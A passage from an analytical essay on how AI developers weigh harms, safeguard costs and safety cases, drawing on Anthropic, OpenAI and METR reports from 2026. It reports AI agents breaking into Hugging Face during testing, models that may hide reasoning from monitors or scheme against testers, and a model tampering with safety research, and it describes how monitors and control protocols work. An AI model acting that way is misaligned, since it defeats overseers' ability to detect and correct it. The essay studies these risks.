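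Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many lacked screening that could have stopped even attackers with basic technical training. Anthropic later used the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

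Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world harm. It was still right to change the rating, because the February rating should have reflected what contractors might have done with the classifiers off. Learning later that they apparently did nothing dangerous doesn't change that. According to The Next Web, the company also said that finding the gap made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

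Such a doubt, even a small one, can matter more than a safeguard's measured performance. Suppose S is $100 million and a filter prevents 95% of the loss, leaving $5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the filter isn't running where attackers would use the model, a problem that accuracy tests wouldn't detect, the expected remaining loss is $14.5 million. Improving the filter to 99% would reduce this only to $10.9 million, while confirming that the original filter was running everywhere would bring it back to $5 million.

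The label shows little of this. The misalignment rating made the same move in the August report, as Axios reported, for quite different reasons.

### If the harm has no known upper bound

Three authors writing for MIRI object that developers don't know the limits of what could go wrong. Engineers can plan for the worst bridge collapse because it will not kill a billion people, but a frontier model might do things that nobody foresaw, with consequences as bad as human extinction. The three conclude that a framework listing foreseeable harms and guarding against each one implies more confidence than anyone should have.

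This is a serious problem for estimates of S, but how serious depends on how quickly catastrophes become rarer as they get larger. If a catastrophe ten times as large is only a third as likely, each tenfold increase in size adds more than three times as much expected loss as the last, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest catastrophe the estimate includes. If a catastrophe ten times as large is a twentieth as likely, each increase adds half as much as the last, and the worst cases hardly affect the total.

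Past epidemics suggest that the worst cases can account for much of the expected harm. Righetti compared several estimates of the average deaths in a major epidemic, most of which were between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. An analyst who leaves out the most extreme scenarios without saying so may therefore be omitting more than half of the expected harm.

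A developer can limit the probability of a catastrophe without knowing exactly how bad it would be. For example, it could decide to accept no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of any incident that kills over a million people. Extinction also sets an upper limit on the number of deaths, but that limit is far too high to be reassuring. For a harm that large, people mostly disagree about whether it could happen and how likely it is.

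The MIRI paper is consistent with much of this. It asks companies to publish estimates of the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, and to say how much remaining risk they would accept, even if the numbers are guesses. So its objection doesn't show that developers should give up on estimating the size of harms, and it is strongest against policies that contain no estimates.

The five policies they examined date from December 2023 to March 2025. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and allows a safety margin when deciding what risk to accept. That partly answers them, but the framework sets no numerical limit on the probability. Even with a limit, experts might defend estimates on either side of it, and a developer that fell back on minimax would base its decision entirely on the worst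 possible harm.

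## When the cost of preventing a harm is unknown

A developer with a good estimate of a harm still can't say whether a safeguard is worth installing until it knows the safeguard's downsides. The developer can see the added computing cost on its bill within days, but many of the other downsides fall on other people, and nobody may ever measure them.

### Who bears the costs

| Cost | Who bears it | What the developer can learn before release |
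|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The developer, and customers if prices rise | Nearly all of it |
| Legitimate work blocked | Users | How often it happens in tests, but not what each failure costs |
| Lost privacy | Customers whose data the developer keeps | How much data it will keep, but not how much customers will mind |
| Delay | The developer, and anyone waiting for the model | Its own spending, but not what the wait costs others |
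| Weaker access for defenders | Security teams and the people they protect | How much worse the restricted model is, but not how many more attacks will succeed |
| Benefits forgone | The public | Very little |
| New risks | Potentially anyone | Only the risks it thinks to test for |

These costs overlap. If a month's delay holds up vaccine research, a developer that lists the loss under both "delay" and "benefits forgone" counts it twice.

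A developer's own cost can also be very different from the cost to society. If a restriction loses a developer $50 million in sales because its customers switch to a similar model from a rival, most of that money goes to the rival, so society loses much less than $50 million. The safeguard will also prevent less harm if the rival's model is poorly protected. In other cases, the developer's cost is lower than society's. If criminals break into a hospital because its security staff couldn't use Astra, the hospital's losses don't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

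Restricting Astra costs OpenAI some sales of defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune (2026) reports the company sees as a critical revenue stream. The first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Smaller organisations outside that group presumably bore more of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems.

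Anthropic tried to reduce this cost when it restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) describes how the company gave access and $100 million in usage credits to a coalition that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Those organisations maintain software that billions of people use, so their repairs also protect people who never had access to the model.

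### Computing power

Developers can measure fairly precisely how much extra computing power a safeguard needs, but the figures are easy to misread. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, are filters trained on conversations that a model generates from written rules about what to allow and block. They increased the computing power needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 customer conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

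In January 2026, Anthropic described a more efficient version, Constitutional Classifiers++, which screens every exchange with a simple check and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. It used about one-fortieth of the computing power of a baseline that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of real customer traffic. A developer that had rejected classifiers in 2025 because of the 23.7% overhead would have been treating an early figure as permanent.

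After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that use tools in training and testing. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

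OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. It says the figure varies a lot between tasks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too broad because the 20% applies only to the inference being monitored. If a company spends $100 million on computing, and $30 million of that is for monitored inference, monitoring costs about $6 million, or 6% of its total computing spending.

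The 20% also leaves out staff time and delayed research. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting that work resume, and a significant number of types were still paused on 18 August. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards but gave no figure.

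A developer can always lower its monitoring costs by monitoring less. Anthropic checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions its models take through common internal coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. So a figure for monitoring costs means little unless the developer also says how much it monitors.

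### Legitimate work blocked

A refusal rate can be low on average but high for a few people. If 1% of conversations concern biology and every wrongful refusal falls among them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that 5% of biology conversations are wrongly refused. The actual rate may be higher with newer models, since Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's recent biology classifiers as "draconian".

The damage from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When a company's own software is calling the model, the task stops. The same mistake might delay one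 user by a few seconds and lose another a night's work.

OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more of this friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and it planned to adjust them as it learned more. That is a reasonable way to handle an uncertain cost when the harm could be severe.

Anthropic found a way to reduce the harm each false alarm does to users. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 is far better than both at skills such as exploiting software flaws. A user whom the classifiers wrongly flag still gets help, but from a less capable model. Anthropic can measure the difference in capability between the two models before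 release.

### Risks created by safeguards

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) distinguishes the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the measure creates or worsens. It sorts countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. When a countervailing risk is of the same type but falls on different people, Graham and Wiener call it a risk transfer. Limits on Astra would cause a risk transfer if they protected one company from hackers but stopped another from finding its own weaknesses.

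*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a less obvious example. Anthropic checks its customers' identities and tries to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. These measures make stealing Claude's weights, the numbers that training produces, relatively more attractive. A thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters.

Another example is data retention. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. It says it has caught several real attacks only by comparing requests over time. But customers who had chosen to have nothing stored would lose that protection, and thieves could target the stored conversations.

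Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also backfire. Mowshowitz warns that a developer that lets the results influence training will end up training models to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

Even an unlikely countervailing risk can reverse a decision. A safeguard that prevents an expected loss of $60 million and costs $20 million to run looks clearly worthwhile. But if it also has a 5% chance of enabling a theft that does $1 billion of damage, its expected cost rises from $20 million to $70 million. That is more than the loss it prevents, so the developer should look for a better safeguard.

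### The argument against pausing alone

The largest downside that any developer claims for a safeguard comes from pausing work while others continue. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. According to the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe.

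The argument has four premises:

1. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one of them pauses, others will continue without strong protections.
3. The developer that pauses will lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. The resulting harm will be greater than the harm the pause prevents.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't make any one developer's share small. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping, whatever its competitors were doing.

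There is little evidence for the second premise. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown in August might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber risks. A week later, Anthropic reported that it was not slowing development broadly, which fits the prediction that rivals carry on. But OpenAI's pause was short and partial, and Anthropic has stronger protections than many developers, so this is weak evidence about what careless developers would do during a long pause. Anthropic's policy also says the situation the company fears has not yet arisen.

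Anthropic's February risk report also contains evidence against the idea that rivals would continue at the same speed if Anthropic paused. Anthropic writes that its work may help other developers advance, since they can train on its models' outputs, infer its methods, and attract investment because it has shown that the business is viable. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks Anthropic's lead is having a large effect on OpenAI. If so, a pause would slow Anthropic's rivals somewhat.

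Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster development leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous and less time for governments to respond. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it may bring very advanced AI before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could accelerate even more.

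The third premise depends heavily on the length of the pause. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer, yet still released a leading model on 3 September. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new secure systems, while other research waited. A developer can evidently pause its riskiest work for a few weeks without giving up safety research. During a two-year pause, however, it might lose the revenue and staff it needs, and its models might become too outdated to reveal much about the newest ones.

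The fourth premise needs numbers that nobody has. Some arithmetic at least shows what they would have to be. If a developer accounts for a share s of the total risk, a pause that removes all of that risk still lowers the total unless the risk from everyone else rises by more than

s / (1 − s)

The break-even rise is 11% for a developer responsible for 10% of the risk and 67% for one responsible for 40%. The argument is therefore weakest for a developer whose models are unusually dangerous, unless its safety research is also unusually valuable to everyone else. Anthropic's policy doesn't include estimates of the share of the risk or the rise.

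Critics can also object that every developer could make this argument. If five companies each refuse to pause because the other four won't, none pauses, even if all five would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem. It wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments and, according to Axios, called for a global pause in June. These positions are consistent because a pause by everyone would avoid the problem in the second premise.

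In its policy, Anthropic also makes two promises that depend on competitors, both about models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. It will delay such a model if it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay one to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case.

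These promises help less than they might, because they put the burden of proof on the case for delay. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. That promise also doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and the first doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell whether a competitor will soon have a comparable model. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

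The argument also applies only to pausing, and a developer has many other options that would set it back less. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and decided against releasing Model 2 while continuing its research. Even if all four premises are true, they give no reason to skip a filter or a security upgrade that the developer can adopt without falling behind.

### Benefits in Anthropic's risk reports

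Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. The February report names three kinds of benefit from staying among the leading developers: the company can put extra effort into especially useful applications such as medicine and education, make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and inform governments and the public about what AI can do.

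The report gives few numbers for these benefits. Nonprofits get discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. Neither figure shows how much anyone gained, or how much they would have gained from a competitor's model. That comparison matters because Anthropic says the section is about benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole.

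Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" mainly because it judged the risks to be low. It did not put benefits and risks on a common scale, and it treated its possible acceleration of other developers as a caveat that was difficult to analyse. METR had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its low risk rating for automated research, so part of the basis for the conclusion was in doubt. Anthropic acknowledged that the benefits section would matter more if the risks rose.

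In February, Anthropic rated three of its four main risks "very low" and the fourth "low". By August it rated all four "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the models still passed the test, though Anthropic warned that this could change as they became more capable. Mowshowitz lists benefits from the August report, including the restricted release of Mythos Preview, the company's limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for safety laws, and its research on jobs, but he gives no estimate of the value of any of them.

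Many of these items address dangers that AI development creates. Careful safeguards on a powerful model are a benefit only if someone less careful would otherwise build a similar one. The benefits section therefore relies on much the same assumption as the argument against pausing unilaterally. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the claims and can see both sides of the overall question, but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its existence is worthwhile.

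This kind of test also can't show whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a company's work brings $500 million in benefits and $100 million in expected harm, and a $10 million safeguard would prevent $60 million of that harm. The company passes the test with or without the safeguard. It should install the safeguard, but it would learn this only by comparing the safeguard's $10 million cost with the $60 million in harm it would prevent.

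### Trials that make the cost clearer

In case C, the loss is 10 and the safeguard may cost either 2 or 22, so a developer that goes by expected cost leaves the safeguard out. If the true cost is 2, the developer gives up a gain of 8 because it hasn't checked. If the figures are yearly, it gives up that gain every year until somebody checks the cost.

A trial to measure the safeguard's cost may be cheap. If the cost rises in proportion to use, running the safeguard on 5% of traffic for one month costs at most 5% × 22 ÷ 12, or about 0.09, while knowing the cost is worth 4 a year. Building the safeguard might cost much more than the trial, but the developer could start with a rough version.

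To measure wrongful blocking, a developer can run a filter in observation-only mode, which records what the filter would have blocked without blocking anything. If the filter flags 40 out of 10,000 harmless conversations, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. Someone has to read the flagged conversations to confirm that they are harmless, and the sample has to include enough biologists or security researchers to show how the filter affects them.

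Observation alone does not prevent the harm during the trial. If the harm is severe, the developer should start with the safeguard on and test the effect of loosening it for a small group. OpenAI's staged access to Astra worked roughly this way.

Developers don't always have a reason to measure what a safeguard would cost. They would pay much of that cost, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so a vague claim that prevention is too expensive may suit them better than a measurement. British workplace law deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Under a similar rule, a developer that wanted to leave out a safeguard would have to run a trial to measure its cost.

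Small trials reveal much less about the largest costs. A two-week pause in training can't show how a two-year pause would affect a company or how its rivals would respond. But OpenAI did learn what its own pause cost in computing, staff time and delayed research, and if it published those figures, other developers wouldn't have to guess them.

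## What a safety case can and cannot show

After a developer has tested for a harm, estimated its size and worked out the downsides of safeguards, it can use a safety case to turn the results into a decision that other people can check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where companies used to show that a design was safe by following detailed rules. After several accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not lead companies to examine their own systems thoroughly. A company that writes a safety case has to explain why its system is safe enough, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

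### The parts of a safety case

A developer starts a safety case with a top claim about an outcome. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer claims that its model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A claim to have followed best practice is not enough, because a developer can follow best practice and still release a dangerous model.

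The developer also states the context in which the claim holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, plus a limited amount of further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

Next, the developer divides the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check and supports each with evidence. The developer also has to give an argument, which explains why the sub-claims together establish the top claim.

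Suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help beginners make a dangerous virus. The top claim in its safety case is that the release adds less than a one in 10,000 chance per year that a beginner starts an epidemic. The context is that people can reach the model only through the developer's own service, which filters biology questions. The table shows one way to divide the claim, using invented figures. A defeater is a specific reason why part of the case might be false.

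| Sub-claim | Uncertainty | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners can't do the laboratory work even with the model's help (5% chance that this is wrong) | Existence | A trial with novices | The trial used an older model |
| If they can, the model adds at most a 0.5% chance of an epidemic per year without the filter | Size | A risk model based on past attacks | The model might attract people who would never otherwise have tried |
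| The filter prevents 90% of those epidemics | Size | Jailbreak tests | Some accounts bypass the filter |
| The model can't help a beginner cause an epidemic in any other way | Existence | Threat modelling and red-teaming | A beginner might pay a commercial laboratory to do the hard part |

If the last sub-claim is true, the added chance of an epidemic is 5% × 0.5% × 10%, or one in 40,000 per year, which is within the limit. The top claim holds as long as the chance that beginners can do the laboratory work is below 20%. If a new trial showed that they can, the added chance would rise to one in 2,000 per year, and the developer would need a filter that prevents at least 98% of the epidemics.

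The developer could also be wrong about the context. Anthropic discovered that its biology classifiers had been off for contractors. Even if every test of those classifiers was accurate, a safety case that assumed they were on would have been wrong.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three main types of argument.

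In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If the argument succeeds, it establishes that the harm doesn't exist, so the developer doesn't need to know how many people would attempt an attack or how well a filter works. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers already rely on this reasoning when their frameworks treat a model below a capability threshold as safe, but a safety case would also have to justify the choice of threshold. Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, and OpenAI could not have made one about Astra and cyberattacks.

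In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing the harm but claims that safeguards will prevent it. This partly answers the question of size, because it concerns how much of the loss safeguards prevent. Stronger safeguards usually block more legitimate work, but the developer can complete the argument without mentioning this.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but is not disposed to. For harms that a model causes on its own initiative, this can show that no pathway exists, since the model would never take the first step. If the model would take that step in one task in a million, the pathway exists and the question becomes how large the risk is. Astra behaved very differently in OpenAI's tests than in AISI's simulations, so a developer would need evidence from many kinds of situation. The argument is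 less useful for misuse, because the attacker supplies the bad intention and the model only has to comply.

No argument of these types answers the question of cost.

The wording of a claim can also hide which question the developer has answered. Barrett and colleagues work through an illustrative fragment of a safety case that includes the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". The supporting argument is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no new kind of attack has ever done more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The claim sounds like it is about whether a risk exists, but the argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the damage would stay below $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues don't present the fragment as a strong argument, and they note that it ignores non-financial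 harms.

### Three kinds of defeater

In the same fragment, the developer claims that it would take a dangerous model offline within a day, citing a successful test of its emergency procedure. A critic could raise three kinds of defeater against this claim. Evidence that the company had once left a dangerous model running for a week would be a rebutting defeater, because it suggests that the claim is false. Incomplete test records would be an undermining defeater, because they make the evidence less reliable. With an undercutting defeater, the critic accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. For example, the test might have gone perfectly, but executives might still hesitate when a real shutdown would cost them millions of dollars.

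A rebutting defeater makes the harm look more likely. The other two kinds remove a reason to think it is unlikely, which may leave the developer not knowing either way. The two meanings of "we cannot rule it out" differ in the same way.

### Confidence under Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues assess confidence with Assurance 2.0, a general method for safety cases by Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first builds the positive case, in which every step follows logically and the evidence carries enough weight. Weight depends on how much the evidence changes the probability of a claim. One measure is

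log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

where P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(C|E) is the probability after it. A test that raises a developer's confidence from 95% to 96% scores about 0.01. One that raises it from 50% to 96% scores about 0.65, although the final confidence is the same. A developer that was already sure its model was harmless may therefore have a confident safety case with very little evidence in it.

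Critics then look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues want some of these critics to come from outside the company, because people who write a safety case for their own model have a motive to conclude it is safe. The developer tries to answer each defeater or change the system so that the defeater no longer applies.

Any doubts that remain are called residual doubts. If any of them is serious, the case fails. If all are minor, someone decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Calling a doubt minor is already a judgement about its size, and accepting the risk is a tradeoff, so the method leaves an important part of the decision to the end.

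A developer may have too many defeaters to investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, how badly it would damage the logic, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. This is sensible, but it would also help to ask whether resolving a defeater could change the decision. In the virus example, a better trial that lowered the 5% to 1% would raise confidence but leave the decision the same, because the case already meets its limit. An audit of the filter could change the decision, because if attackers could easily get around it, the added chance of an epidemic would be one in 4,000, which is over the limit.

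Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, play the part of experts and estimate how likely eight defeaters from an existing cyber safety case template were to be correct. Seven of the defeaters got probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The eighth, that models might scheme to get around the testers' training, got 19%.

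Ten repetitions gave similar results, so other people can reproduce the numbers. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right. The method produced better-calibrated probabilities than the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 general questions, but probably few of those questions were similar to asking whether a company would shut down its own product.

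### Why multiplying confidence misleads

One way to estimate a developer's confidence in a whole safety case is to multiply its confidence in each sub-claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). At 99.3% each, overall confidence in a case with 100 components would be about 50%.

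A developer that writes down 100 assumptions could therefore get a lower score than one that writes down seven and leaves 93 unstated. The product also leaves out hazards that nobody listed.

Multiplying also assumes that the components fail for unrelated reasons. If only one mistake, such as testing an outdated copy of the model, could make any of the seven false, the developer could be 99.3% sure of the whole fragment. Assuming independence can instead make a developer overconfident when it has two separate arguments for the same claim, as with several tests that share a weakness.

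A correct product gives only the probability that the whole argument holds. A model can be safe when that argument fails, so a 5% doubt about a safety case does not mean a 5% chance of disaster. In the virus example, a very good filter could keep the risk within the limit even if beginners turned out to be capable of the laboratory work.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute confidence numbers and recommend using them only to compare versions of an argument or to decide where to do more work. In a study that interviewed 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

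A developer can instead include the probability in the claim, as in "the chance of an epidemic is below one in 10,000 per year". A critic can then challenge the estimate of the harm separately from the quality of the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers may also be able to defend such a claim more confidently than a claim of no risk.

### What "safe enough" leaves out

Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. Neither phrase has a meaning until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. The limit in the virus example is one in 10,000 per year, and the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a thousand times lower. Testing a model cannot show which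 limit is right, because that depends on what people gain from the model and what they would have to give up to make it safer.

Most safety cases for AI take the risk limit as given. In Britain, by contrast, safety cases for hazardous sites such as nuclear plants generally have to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires considering the cost of further safety measures.

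Suppose an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage. If the risk is one in 40,000 per year, the expected loss is $25 million a year. A better filter that halved the risk for $2 million a year would prevent an expected loss of $12.5 million a year. The British rule would require the developer to buy the filter, but the developer's safety case gives it no reason to, because the model is already within the limit.

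A sound safety case can also hide the fact that a safeguard costs too much. The original filter prevents an expected loss of $225 million a year. If it also blocked $300 million worth of vaccine research, the safety case would be just as convincing, but the developer would be better off looking for a different filter.

A safety case that concludes a system is "safe enough" includes a decision about how much risk to accept. If safety cases are supposed to supply the facts and leave managers to weigh the costs, as a defender could argue and much as the National Research Council recommended for chemicals, that decision belongs to the managers. The analysts could instead report the estimated risk, as Jeffrey advised scientists to do, and let the managers set the limit on acceptable risk.

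### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Buhl and colleagues write mainly about decisions to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

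The documents should cover three kinds of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn:

- To keep training from producing bad behaviour, staff and automated tools check the training data and the scoring, and repair tasks in which a model could get a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
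- To contain the model, the company puts several layers of security around the systems in which it runs, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what the model does.
- Monitoring has to catch known types of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training stops automatically.

A colleague outside the group that wrote the case then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace what a misaligned model has contributed to other work, such as training data or grades for another model. OpenAI had begun applying the guidelines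 and expected to revise them. At about the same time, it paused training of its newest model after reports that AI agents had reached sensitive systems and behaved unexpectedly.

The guidelines mainly support a control argument, with some evidence about trustworthiness. That makes sense for a company whose agents had already broken into Hugging Face. But most of the requirements are about what staff should do, and Buhl and colleagues don't accept a list of good practices as a safety case. A training team could follow every step without agreeing on how likely a break-out is or how much risk would be too much. The dissent report helps, since its author has to assess the risk, but it mentions no limit to compare that risk with.

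Whoever writes the dissent report might think of a hazard that the safety case does not list, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. But OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour it already knows about, so it is better prepared to respond to an unexpected hazard than to search for one.

卜's list of subjects for the documents omits cost, although the article predicts that the rules could make training longer and more expensive. The leaders who can veto a run will presumably consider the cost of stopping it anyway. OpenAI tries to counter that pressure by including the quality of the safety case and the response to any incident in the performance reviews of the executives responsible for the run. A written cost estimate would let reviewers see how much cost had influenced the decision.

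### METR's review of a "very low" rating

The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had the same parts as a safety case, though the report was not a formal one. The top claim was that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic supported this with an inability argument, claiming that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research and treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. The main evidence was the staff survey, which had 16 respondents.

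Many of the faults METR found are undermining defeaters, because they concern the survey. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same, even though a 40% chance is not very low.

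Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Asking only the people with worrying answers to reconsider makes a reassuring result more likely. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a stricter safety level. METR had another reason for doubt because its own trials suggested that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

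METR also raised two undercutting defeaters, which would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted evidence from several fields.

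METR had no rebutting defeater, that is, no evidence that the conclusion was false, and it agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its rating. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

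METR's complaint is therefore about how Anthropic reasoned about whether a harm exists. The survey was meant to show that the model lacked an ability, and the point about acceleration exposed a pathway that Anthropic's argument did not cover. METR did not dispute any estimate of how much damage automated research would do.

Poor reasoning matters even when the conclusion is correct, because the developer is likely to use the same reasoning for its next model. Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also recommended measures that might give earlier warning, such as how much research progress the company makes per unit of computing power.

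After sharing its criticisms, METR expected Anthropic to make two changes to the report. Anthropic would disclose that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, an omission METR had counted as a significant issue. It would also add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that employees had considered, which METR had counted as a minor issue. These changes would correct the description of the survey but would not answer METR's objections to the argument.

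Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it let METR publish and redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive details but not block publication.

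## Anthropic's August 2026 argument that misalignment risk is low

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued about misalignment at greater length and with more care than in the argument about automated research that METR had criticised. The report is probably the most explicit attempt by any developer to separate the probability of a harm from its size. It considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "low" for Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, as of 15 July.

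### What Anthropic means by misalignment

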